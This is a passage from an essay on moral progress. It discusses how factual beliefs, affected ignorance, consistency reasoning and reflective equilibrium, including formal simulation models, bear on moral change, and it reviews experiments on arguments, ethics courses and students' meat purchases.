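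This suggests testing real cases by imagining that someone held the old factual belief again and asking what they would then think right. Lewis's modern reader would think it right to execute witches, but an opponent of the death penalty would not. Improvement is less secure in a society that has changed only its factual beliefs, because that society could return to its old verdicts if somebody spread the old error, or reach terrible new ones through a new error, as eugenicists did with false claims about heredity.

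### Duncker and Brandt on moral disagreement

In a 1939 article in the journal *Mind*, the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued that many differences between moral codes are like the case of the witches. He thought that when two societies disagree about what looks like the same act, they usually understand the act differently. His best-known example is lending at interest. A medieval borrower was often a poor man trying to get through a bad winter, and charging him interest meant profiting from his misery. Under capitalism, a typical borrower invests the money and expects to earn more than the interest. Medieval and modern people could therefore agree that it is wrong to exploit someone's need and still disagree about lending at interest.

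Duncker used the term "situational meaning" for the way people understand an act in its circumstances. He claimed that people who give an act the same meaning will tend to judge it the same way. If he was right, better knowledge could in principle settle much moral disagreement, and there would be few cooks like the last one in the table.

Richard Brandt accepted that many disagreements disappear in the way Duncker described, but thought that only fieldwork could show whether they all do. Among the Hopi in Arizona, he found that children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. An informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi minded this less than white Americans did, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death. He found none, and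 so took the difference to be a basic one.

Moody-Adams mainly objects that it is very hard to establish that two peoples understand an act in the same way. A fieldworker can ask only about the beliefs he has thought of, and a belief he hasn't thought of might explain why the two peoples judge the act differently. It is also hard to say what "white Americans" thought about animals, since many who would have stopped a child from tormenting a bird had no objection to what happened in slaughterhouses.

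Her criticism weakens Brandt's evidence, but it does not establish Duncker's claim. If every moral disagreement is taken as a sign of some undiscovered difference in belief about the act, no observation could count against the claim. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to find out what people believe about an act before asking whether they approve of it. Brandt tried to do this, and his result remains some evidence that facts alone would not settle every dispute.

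### Whether correcting a belief changes the attitude

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by giving people a fact and measuring how their opinions change. In a 2015 article, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave randomly chosen Americans information about inequality and taxes. Those who learned how much incomes differed became considerably more worried about inequality, but hardly changed their minds about most taxes and benefits. The estate tax was an exception, as support for it doubled when people learned how few estates pay it. Many had presumably opposed the tax because they thought it fell on ordinary families, and the new fact removed that reason.

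Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin had less success changing attitudes to immigration. Americans greatly overestimate how many of the country's residents were born abroad. In seven survey experiments over eleven years, the researchers told some participants the true figure. Participants' estimates became more accurate, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that these attitudes had never rested on the figure, just as the neighbour's belief that murderers deserve to die doesn't rest on evidence about deterrence.

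In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. The students found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and on average reported holding their original opinions more strongly afterwards. But they were judging how much their own minds had changed, which people do badly. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, that compared randomly assigned groups. They found no sign that unwelcome evidence strengthens the opinions it contradicts. People do seem to respond to facts, but often not enough to change their verdict.

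Moral verdicts can also influence what people believe about the facts. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto asked people whether certain acts were wrong regardless of their results, and what results they expected. They used invented dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, and real controversies such as the death penalty and harsh interrogation. The more strongly people condemned an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. For example, people who think torture is wrong even when it works also tend to believe that it doesn't work. This pattern was stronger among people who felt more moral conviction and among those who thought they knew more about the subject.

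These correlations do not show which belief came first, so Liu and Ditto added an experiment. Participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty is inherently moral or one arguing that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay gave information about the death penalty's effects, but readers still changed their beliefs about the drawbacks and benefits of executions to fit the essay they read.

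This complicates the cook's calculation, which assumed that she estimates p without considering what the answer would require her to do. If she dislikes the trouble of stunning, she might find faults in the study of injured crabs and settle on 0.15 instead of 0.31. Her principle would then permit what she already wanted to do. A 2010 experiment by Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian suggests that people's judgments about animals can shift in this way. Participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show moral concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly reduced how far participants credited the cow with the mental states needed for suffering.

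Liu and Ditto's findings therefore give us a reason to distrust some factual premises, especially those that make a verdict painless. They do not show that facts have no influence, since support for the estate tax would not have doubled if people always chose their facts to suit their opinions.

### Is better knowledge necessary, or enough?

In *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress*, Liberti (2025) defines epistemic progress as forming more accurate moral judgments, which takes more than learning facts. Most accounts of moral progress require it, but Michael Klenk and Hanno Sauer have argued that people can't control how their judgments form. Stress, tiredness, the wording of a question and even its language affect moral judgments, although none of them is morally relevant. If moral progress requires judgments free of such influences, people may be unable to achieve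 it.

Liberti considers whether epistemic progress is both necessary and sufficient for moral progress, necessary but not sufficient, or neither. She rejects the first option because people can manage their biases and intellectual vices, such as gullibility, but can't fully control them, so full moral progress would be impossible. This objection seems too strict, because a person who becomes less biased has improved even if some bias remains. Science also makes progress even though scientists have biases.

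She finds the second possibility more promising. People often know what they ought to do and don't do it, so they need motivation as well as accurate judgment. Better factual knowledge is likewise not sufficient for moral progress. The food writer Parker Bowles, in *Shell we?*, describes giving up octopus after a documentary made one seem "so sweet, so human". He then reflected that pigs are just as sentient and intelligent, and that he eats them with a clear conscience. He went back to eating octopus so as not to be a hypocrite. His tone is playful, but he had accepted the facts about both animals, and they did not settle what he should eat.

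It is not always necessary either, as Cindy's switch away from average utilitarianism shows. Liberti defends the third possibility with a subtler example from Iris Murdoch. A woman, M, thinks her daughter-in-law, D, is vulgar, noisy and juvenile. M suspects that she herself is snobbish and jealous, so she decides to look again, and gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple, lively and youthful. D has not changed (Murdoch lets us suppose that she is dead or far away) and M always behaved well towards her, so only M's view of D has changed.

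Liberti takes M to have progressed morally by turning her attention away from herself, and thinks this allowed M to see D accurately. On this view, moral progress is necessary and sufficient for epistemic progress. But it follows logically that epistemic progress is also necessary and sufficient for moral progress, which is the possibility Liberti rejected. Her proposal makes better sense as a claim about explanation, that people judge more accurately because they attend more generously, and not the other way round.

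M has no new information about D, but if Murdoch is right that D was never vulgar, M corrects a mistake about her. This correction is both factual and moral, since a word like "vulgar" both describes and condemns. The example also shows that a person must be willing to look at the facts, not just have them available.

### Affected ignorance

Some people avoid facts that could change their moral views. In a 1994 article, Moody-Adams revived an old term for this, affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. She was replying to philosophers who argue that slaveholders in ancient societies should be excused because their culture left them unable to see that slavery was wrong. In her view, people usually had enough evidence and avoided it. A person can do this by giving cruelty a harmless name, or by telling subordinates to get results and not to report how.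 Parents can accept expensive presents from a son without asking where he gets the money. She thinks the most common form is refusing to consider that an accepted practice might be wrong.

This last form is the most open to objection. The parents surely have a suspicion that they are avoiding, but someone who has never heard a custom questioned may have none, and it is hard to call their ignorance a choice. Moody-Adams can reply that slaves had always made their suffering obvious, if only by running away, but this reply is weaker for shrimps than for slavery.

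The cook's example can be used to distinguish affected ignorance from ordinary ignorance. When she put p at 0.1 and boiled her crabs, the expected harm was 1. If she could have found out for certain whether crabs suffer, there was a 10 per cent chance she would have learned that they do, and she would then have stunned them at a loss of 2. Otherwise she would have gone on boiling them and done no harm. Her expected loss would have fallen from 1 to 0.2, so by her own principle she should have been willing to accept a loss of up to 0.8 to get the answer. If getting it would have meant a greater loss, she could reasonably have remained ignorant. If she could have had it at no loss and still refused, her ignorance would have been affected, because she would have been avoiding a fact that might require her, by her own principle, to change her habit.

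People sometimes choose not to learn how their decisions affect others, even when the information is free. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed this in 2007 with a game in which one player decides how much money two people get. The player could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave the other person $5. When players knew both people's payments, 74 per cent chose the equal split. In another version, players saw only their own payments but could click a button to see the other person's for free. About 44 per cent did not click. Where the hidden payments were the same as in the original game, only 38 per cent chose the equal split.

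The groups were small, but a 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues, covering more than 6,500 participants in similar experiments, found similar results. About 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. Some participants may not have bothered to click, but the review also found signs that people stay ignorant as an excuse to act selfishly and still think well of themselves.

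Governments can also leave questions unexamined. British ministers can add more invertebrates to the list of sentient animals, and evidence about the sentience of some insects is growing, including species farmed for food and animal feed. Yet Veit and the other signatories point out that no standing process determines when ministers have to consider this evidence.

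## Making moral views consistent

People can also change their minds without learning anything new. Cindy gave up average utilitarianism once she saw what it implied, and she could have worked that out just by thinking. Someone who thinks for longer can notice overlooked consequences of their opinions and compare opinions they had never considered together. If some of these conflict, at least one has to change.

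### Treating like cases alike

In everyday moral arguments, people mostly compare cases. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call one form of this consistency reasoning, in which a person revises a moral judgment because they have treated two cases differently without a relevant difference between them. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, quotes their main example, from wartime Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind and near death at a family's door. The mother admired him, but the Nazis would murder the family if they found out it had helped him, so she reluctantly concluded that they had to hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The idea of that family surrendering Marius repelled her. She could see no morally relevant difference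 between the two cases, and the family decided to help Jan despite the danger.

Her two judgments were about different people, so they did not strictly contradict each other. Campbell and Kumar call them practically inconsistent, meaning they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same case.

In their model, quick emotional reactions and slow deliberate thinking take turns. Paulo goes through it with Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving in a distant country:

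1. The person reacts quickly to both cases. They feel that they must save the drowning child even if it ruins a new suit, but that they may spend their money on luxuries instead of feeding the distant child.
2. On reflection, they notice that the cases look alike although their reactions differ. They think of a difference that might explain this, such as distance, and consult their intuitions about whether distance matters in itself.
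3. If it doesn't seem to matter, they feel uncomfortable about the inconsistency and want to remove it.
4. They either revise whichever judgment seems less secure, or propose another difference.
5. If they proposed another difference, they change the cases to test it and start again.

For example, a critic might say that only one person can save the drowning child, whereas many people could feed the starving one. Singer therefore added to the case other people who stand around the pond and do nothing. He argued that their inaction doesn't excuse anyone from wading in, so the number of possible rescuers can't be the relevant difference either.

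Any two cases differ in some way, so a person who wants to keep both judgments can always name a difference. The fifth step makes it harder to cheat this way, because the person must treat that difference as morally relevant wherever it occurs. Someone who says that distance cancels the duty to help must also excuse a man who could save a child on another continent by pressing a button but doesn't bother.

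Paulo argues that consistency matters because two contradictory judgments can't both be true, inconsistent people tend to lose their sense of their own integrity, and others find them hard to trust. Whether consistency reasoning changes many people's minds in practice is disputed.

### Giovanni's three claims

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith turns Singer's comparison into a puzzle about Giovanni, who thinks that (a) it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, (b) it is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and (c) there is no morally relevant difference between these cases. Any two of these are compatible, but the three can't all be true.

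A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Suppose Giovanni's credences are 0.95 in (a), 0.70 in (b) and 0.80 in (c), each of which looks reasonable by itself. They add up to 2.45, which is the number of these claims he should expect to be true. But at most two of the claims can be true, so he has to lower his credences by a total of at least 0.45.

| What Giovanni does | (a) Must save the drowning child | (b) May buy the suit | (c) No relevant difference |
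|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credences | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Takes it all from (a) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Takes it all from (b) | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Takes it all from (c) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Takes the same from each | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Rules out that all three are true | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Every row after the first is consistent. Singer hoped his readers would give up (b). Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would give up (c) if he had to give up one claim. Giovanni would be just as consistent if he became unsure whether he has to save the drowning child.

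The last row comes from ruling out the possibility that all three claims are true. If we treat Giovanni's three opinions as independent, the probability of that is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.532, which leaves 0.468. Claim (a) is true in 0.95 − 0.532 = 0.418 of that 0.468, so his new credence in it is 0.418/0.468, or about 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.36 and 0.57 for the other two claims. Giovanni loses the most confidence in the claim he was least sure of, and now leans toward Singer's view. But he would need a reason to treat his opinions as independent, since opinions about the same subject seldom are.

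Becoming consistent can even make Giovanni's beliefs less accurate. If Singer is right, (a) and (c) are true and (b) is false, so Giovanni began with two true beliefs and one false one. Rejecting (c) leaves him with one true belief and two false ones.

### Reflective equilibrium

Giovanni has three claims to reconcile, but a whole moral outlook contains hundreds, including general principles. John Rawls described a method for reconciling them all in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), developing an idea that Nelson Goodman had applied to the rules of logic. A person starts from their considered judgments, those they make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that account for these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, going back and forth until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called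 the result reflective equilibrium.

The judgments can be about general matters as well as particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality". A judgment is something the person believes, while a principle is a proposed summary of those beliefs.

A person is in narrow reflective equilibrium when their moral judgments fit their principles, which they may achieve just by smoothing out irregularities in what they already thought. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires them to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, which could change their outlook completely. Norman Daniels defined the wide version in 1979 as a fit between three sets of beliefs: considered judgments, principles and background theories, such as theories about what a person is or how societies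 work. To reach wide equilibrium, a utilitarian whose principles already match her judgments would also have to consider objections such as Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Daniels added that the background theories need some support of their own. Theories chosen only because they suit the same judgments would not further test her principles.

### A formal model

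Critics have long complained that "fit" is a metaphor. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced it with numbers and ran the method on a computer. Their simulated agent has a fixed list of N sentences, with fixed rules about which ones imply or contradict which. It has commitments, the sentences it accepts, and a theory, a set of principles from the same list. Three measures, each at most 1, assess the combination:

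- Fit compares the commitments with what the theory implies. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the agent has no opinion. Fit is 1 − (total penalty/N)².
- Systematicity is higher when a few principles settle many questions. It is 1 − ((number of principles − 1)/(number of sentences the theory settles))².
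- Faithfulness keeps the agent near its starting point. There is a penalty of 1 for each starting commitment that it has dropped or reversed, and faithfulness is 1 − (total penalty/N)².

The agent's score is a weighted average of fit, systematicity and faithfulness, which Beisbart and colleagues weighted at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their examples. The agent first finds the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The score never falls and the number of combinations of theories and commitments is finite, so the process always ends.

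In one of their runs, the agent has seven sentences, two of them rival principles. Beisbart and colleagues leave the sentences abstract, but the pattern happens to match a familiar set of opinions about killing and saving:

| Verdict | "Never kill an innocent person" | "Always save the most lives" |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to kill one innocent person to save one other | Implies it | Leaves it open |
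| It is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people | Implies it | Implies the opposite |
| It is wrong to kill an innocent person for money | Implies it | Implies it |
| One should divert a trolley from five people towards one | Implies the opposite | Implies it |
| One should save five drowning people rather than one | Leaves it open | Implies it |

The agent starts with all five verdicts, which do not contradict one another, and no opinion about either principle. It then makes four changes:

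1. It adopts a theory of two principles, "always save the most lives" and "it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save one other". The penalties for fit are 1 for the verdict on pushing and 0.3 for each of the rival principles, so fit is 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.9478. Systematicity is 1 − (1/7)² = 0.9796 and faithfulness is 1. The score is 0.35 × 0.9478 + 0.55 × 0.9796 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9705.
2. It brings its commitments into line with the theory, and so decides that pushing the man is not wrong. The score rises to 0.9867.
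3. It drops the second principle, because it gains more in systematicity than it loses in fit. The score is now 0.9908.
4. It gives up its opinion on killing one person to save one other, which no principle now supports, and stops at 0.9918.

In the first step, the computer broke a tie at random. If the tie had gone the other way, the agent would have ended up believing that one must never kill an innocent person, and would have opposed diverting the trolley. Both outcomes score 0.9918, and no other combination scores higher.

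The agent changed its mind about pushing because simple theories score well and its list contained only these candidates. No contradiction forced the change. A philosopher might look for a principle that allows diverting the trolley and forbids pushing, perhaps one against using a person as a tool, but the agent can't add sentences to its list. The result also depends on the weights. If fit had a weight of 0.55 and systematicity 0.35, the agent would stop after the second step and keep both principles.

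Beisbart and colleagues also tested 500 random sets of starting commitments, keeping the arguments the same. In 95 per cent of these runs the agent reached the highest score possible from its starting point. In three quarters of those, its commitments matched its theory exactly, a state they call full equilibrium.

### Do different people end up in the same place?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used this model to compare agents with different starting points. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments and gave each set to two agents with different commitments. Of the 26,000 agents, 13,621 could reach full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of those had only one equilibrium they could reach. The rest had several, and random choices during the process determined which one they reached. This matters to anyone who wants to use the end point of reflection as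 a standard. In 2,444 pairs, both agents had only one reachable equilibrium, but the two agents shared the same equilibrium in only 27 per cent of these pairs.

The agents moved closer together. About 7 per cent of pairs started with compatible commitments, meaning that they could be combined without contradiction, and 31 per cent of paired end points were compatible. Part of this gain is automatic, because Freivogel counted a pair as incompatible if either agent's own commitments were inconsistent, which can happen at the start but not at full equilibrium. In simulations with more weight on systematicity, a larger share of end points were compatible, probably because few theories are both simple and wide in scope.

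Some critics say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 of these reached full equilibrium, at only 22 different end points. But in every one of the 30 sets, each sentence belonged to some end point and its negation belonged to another. So any single moral opinion in the model can survive reflection if starting points vary enough. Freivogel replies that people who discover such disagreements should treat them as a reason to reflect further. His simulated agents don't interact, so the simulations don't test whether that would help. Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* and found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a few equilibria.

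The simulations show that agents can become fully coherent and still contradict one another. But their percentages are not forecasts about real people, who share much of their upbringing and nature, because the simulated sentences had no content and the starting commitments were random.

### Coherent and bad

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath developed this worry in a 2010 article. They imagine someone who starts out confident that morality occasionally requires us to kill people at random. If his other judgments fit this one, he could follow the method correctly and still hold this belief in equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath think the belief would still be unreasonable. Carlsmith mentions a similar figure, an ideally coherent agent who wants as much suffering as possible and makes no mistake by its own values.

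The formal model can't distinguish such people from anyone else, because its measures depend only on the logical relations between sentences. If we replaced the seven sentences about killing and saving with seven monstrous ones that imply and contradict each other in the same pattern, the run would be identical and the final score would still be 0.9918.

Rawls's restriction to considered judgments offers some protection by excluding what people think when they are angry or stand to profit. But the random killer may be calm and disinterested. Wide equilibrium is a better defence, because he would have to explain why morality requires random killing and make this consistent with everything else he believes about people. Most real defenders of cruelty would find this difficult. Racists, for example, have usually relied on false beliefs about the people they despise, and would lose much of their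 case if they had to reconcile it with biology and history. The imagined killer can still make his views consistent if his background theories are strange enough.

Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires a coherent position in which some commitments are also credible independently of how well they fit the rest. This requirement would exclude the killer if his starting judgment lacks such credibility. It also concedes much of Kelly and McGrath's point that coherence isn't enough. Anyone who accepts it still has to explain what makes a moral judgment credible apart from its fit with other commitments.

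Other defenders ask what the critics would use instead. We reject the killer's view because it conflicts with judgments we are very sure of, and we can't step outside all our judgments to check them. Kelly and McGrath can accept this and still hold that some starting judgments are more reasonable than others, and that people who start with reasonable ones will end up with better views. This is plausible, but it doesn't much help someone who wonders whether their own starting judgments were reasonable, since the killer is just as sure of his.

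### Improvement or tidying

Whether people improve by becoming consistent depends on which judgment they give up, and why. As Rehren and Blunden (2024) explain in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Kumar and Campbell expect progress only when people have accurate beliefs about the world and each other, and a social setting in which they can reason fruitfully together. Accurate beliefs matter because a false one can hide an inconsistency. An employer who thinks that women can't do a demanding job sees a relevant difference between male and female applicants, so he sees no inconsistency in treating them differently. Once he learns that women can do the job, he is inconsistent by his own standards if he turns them away.

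Even then, people can remove an inconsistency in the wrong direction. After a court ruled against segregation in its public facilities, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closures, reasoning that the city was treating everyone alike. Closing the pools made the city consistent without making black residents any better off.

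It isn't obvious that Marius's mother improved either. She reacted to the imagined case out of love for her son, which is hardly impartial. Another family would have borne the risk in that case, whereas in the real one she was risking her own children's lives. Some people would call this a relevant difference, while others would say that thinking of Marius helped her appreciate what Jan's life was worth. If the second group is right, she made progress, but consistency alone doesn't settle which group is right.

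Giovanni has the same difficulty, but he has some evidence about which claim to take his 0.45 from. Claim (b) lets him keep his money, and Liu and Ditto's experiments suggest that people shape their beliefs to suit the verdicts they favour. This gives him a reason to trust (b) less, though it doesn't show that (b) is false. If he instead dropped whichever claim was least convenient, he would make his views consistent without necessarily improving them.

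In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) define a kind of moral progress that doesn't depend on removing contradictions. They take a moral objective as given and consider agents with limited time, information and computing power. Such an agent must divide its effort between breadth (the number of individuals and relationships it distinguishes) and depth (the number of steps ahead it looks). Its regret is how much worse its chosen action is, by the given objective, than the best action available to an unlimited reasoner. The agent makes moral progress if it lowers its expected regret by using the same resources better.

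Their example is a moderator of a small online network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better than sparing the connector (a score of −0.088 against −0.297). If she looks ten steps ahead, sparing the connector is better (−0.581 against −0.715), and in the long run the gap widens to about 0.32. A moderator who draws too few distinctions between people does as badly as one who looks only two steps ahead. If she treats the extremists and the connector as a single group, she can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead she looks.

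The short-sighted moderator has not contradicted herself, but she would judge better if she thought further. Kanwal and colleagues therefore identify a benefit of reflection that consistency reasoning does not capture. But they measure this benefit against an objective they do not assess, so by their definition, Carlsmith's coherent agent would also make progress if it planned its cruelty more efficiently.

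## Whether moral reasoning changes opinions for the better

Singer compared the drowning child with the starving child to change readers' minds. People may revise their views less readily than Freivogel's simulated agents, which revise their commitments whenever this raises their score. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that we usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. He wrote that intuitions drive moral reasoning "just as surely as a dog wags its tail" (quoted in Stanley et al., 2019). If he is right, moral philosophy mostly helps people defend what they already thought.

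Many experiments have since tested whether arguments can change moral opinions, but nearly all measure only whether an opinion changed. To tell whether it also improved, researchers need a standard to compare it with, and few have one.

### Experiments with arguments

In 2015, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested how one counterexample affects people's belief in a moral principle. Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle about saving the most lives, then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects what the principle requires. (The textbook case is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs.) Participants agreed with the principle less afterwards, even hours later. A committed utilitarian would say that they should have changed their judgment about the dilemma instead, and the experiment can't settle whether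 that is right.

In one of two experiments that Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene published in 2012, participants first solved short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, which should make people more reflective. They then gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the study.

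Their other experiment is more relevant to whether opinions improve. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, which people tend to condemn whatever arguments they hear. Some then read a strong argument that the siblings did nothing wrong: disgust at incest evolved because it prevented birth defects, and contraception prevents them too. Others read a weak argument, that the siblings had added to the love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among participants who had to wait before answering. People who respond more to good arguments than to bad ones are arguably reasoning well, whether or not incest is wrong. But this result is not secure either. Herec, Sykora and colleagues repeated the experiment twice with Czech students in their own *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which other psychologists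 cite as evidence that intuition drives moral judgment.

In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and four colleagues asked participants to decide what to do in a dilemma, read reasons for and against, and then decide again. Most kept their original decision. That alone doesn't suggest they reasoned badly, since they may have already thought of the same reasons. But participants also tended to give higher ratings to reasons that supported their original decision, much as the students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment did with studies of the death penalty.

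It is also unclear which way reflection shifts people's moral judgments, when it shifts them at all. Rehren and Blunden cite a 2022 review by Rehren of experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection. Most of the experiments found no significant effect on moral judgments. After Rehren adjusted for journals' preference for positive results, the largest group of comparable studies showed no sign that reflection made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

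Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and many used far-fetched dilemmas. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) reports a semester-long study of real moral issues, which gave arguments more time to change students' views. The researchers compared 137 Princeton students taking a moral philosophy course with 62 students who were not taking it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups used a seven-point scale to rate practices such as eating meat, abortion, and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity.

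On the twelve issues the course covered, the philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points further than the other group's. Their views on seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, which the course ran out of time to discuss, did not change. The students also said they had come to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition. Those who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, whereas those who came to rely more on deliberation only became more confident. Oktar and colleagues conclude that philosophy changes minds mainly by making people doubt their intuitions. But the association is weak, since a one-point drop in reliance on intuition went with only about 0.04 points of extra movement.

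Oktar and colleagues measured how far each opinion moved and ignored the direction, so their study can't show whether the students' views improved. The students also didn't converge. On meat and luxuries, where opinions changed most, they began in broad agreement and ended divided.

Courses in professional ethics at least have an agreed standard in the profession's rules, such as getting approval before doing research on people. Oktar and colleagues cite a review of 150 studies of science ethics courses, which found an average improvement of 0.48 standard deviations, and a review of 38 studies of business ethics courses, which found 0.29. But most of these studies tested what students knew or said, and students can learn a profession's rules without acting any better.

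### Meat ethics and meat purchases

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professors of ethics behave much like other professors. The ethicists were no better at giving to charity, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. They were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often. Schwitzgebel therefore expected a class on the ethics of eating meat not to change what students ate. Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer, who had both taught such classes, expected that it would.

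In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer began with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. The meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering involved in producing it. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms. About a week later, 43 per cent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those in the charity groups.

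The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone was looking at their purchases. Receipts help because people who have just heard an argument against meat may claim to eat less of it than they do. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, call this kind of bias a widespread limitation of earlier research.

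Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the study with 730 students, all of whom studied meat ethics. They had receipts for only 113 of them, and compared those 113 with 226 students not taking the courses. The table gives the percentage of purchases that contained meat.

| Study and purchases counted | Meat-ethics students, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Difference between the two changes |
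|---|---|---|---|
| First study, all purchases | 28.1 → 24.8 | 27.9 → 28.7 | −4.1 points |
| First study, $4.99 or more | 51.6 → 45.3 | 51.6 → 51.9 | −6.6 points |
| Second study, all purchases | 29.7 → 23.0 | 30.7 → 30.4 | −6.4 points |
| Second study, $4.99 or more | 50.7 → 41.8 | 52.0 → 53.0 | −9.9 points |

Schwitzgebel's blog post *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021) gives both measures for the same students, and they are easy to confuse. The fall from 30 to 23 per cent is across all purchases, including coffees and chocolate bars. The fall from 51 to 42 per cent is across only purchases of at least $4.99, which are more often meals.

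Both measures are shares of purchases, not amounts of meat. Suppose that 52 of a student's 100 larger purchases contain meat. If she makes the same 100 purchases again and adds 15 expensive snacks without meat, her share falls to 45 per cent although she eats as much meat as before. Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that snacks may sometimes have replaced meat. They found hardly any students who had clearly become vegetarian, and think many cut down a little.

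The evidence is weaker than the table might suggest. In the first study, the researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but only a third used it. Of those who did, about 10 per cent in each group bought something without meat, so the vouchers showed no effect of the classes. When the researchers allowed for differences between students as well as between groups and periods, the effect on all purchases fell just short of statistical significance, though the effect on larger purchases was significant. The second study had so few receipts that it had only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the first study's. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the larger falls in the second study don't show that its classes worked better.

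Schwitzgebel and colleagues also tried to find out what had changed the students' minds. In the second study, half of the discussion groups watched the film and half only read and talked. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35 to 51 per cent in the film groups and from 37 to 56 per cent in the others, so the footage was not needed to change opinions. It may have mattered more for what students bought. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent in the film groups and from 30 to 25 per cent in the others. The first study had used only vegetarian teaching assistants, but in the second, students bought less meat whether or not their teaching assistant was vegetarian.

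This is some evidence that arguments changed opinions, but the students also influenced each other. At the end of each session they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent did, but the rate ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across groups. One teaching assistant said a student had stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

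Students' purchases were also surprisingly weakly related to their stated views. In the second study, meat was in 20 per cent of later purchases by students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, and in 26 per cent of those by students who didn't.

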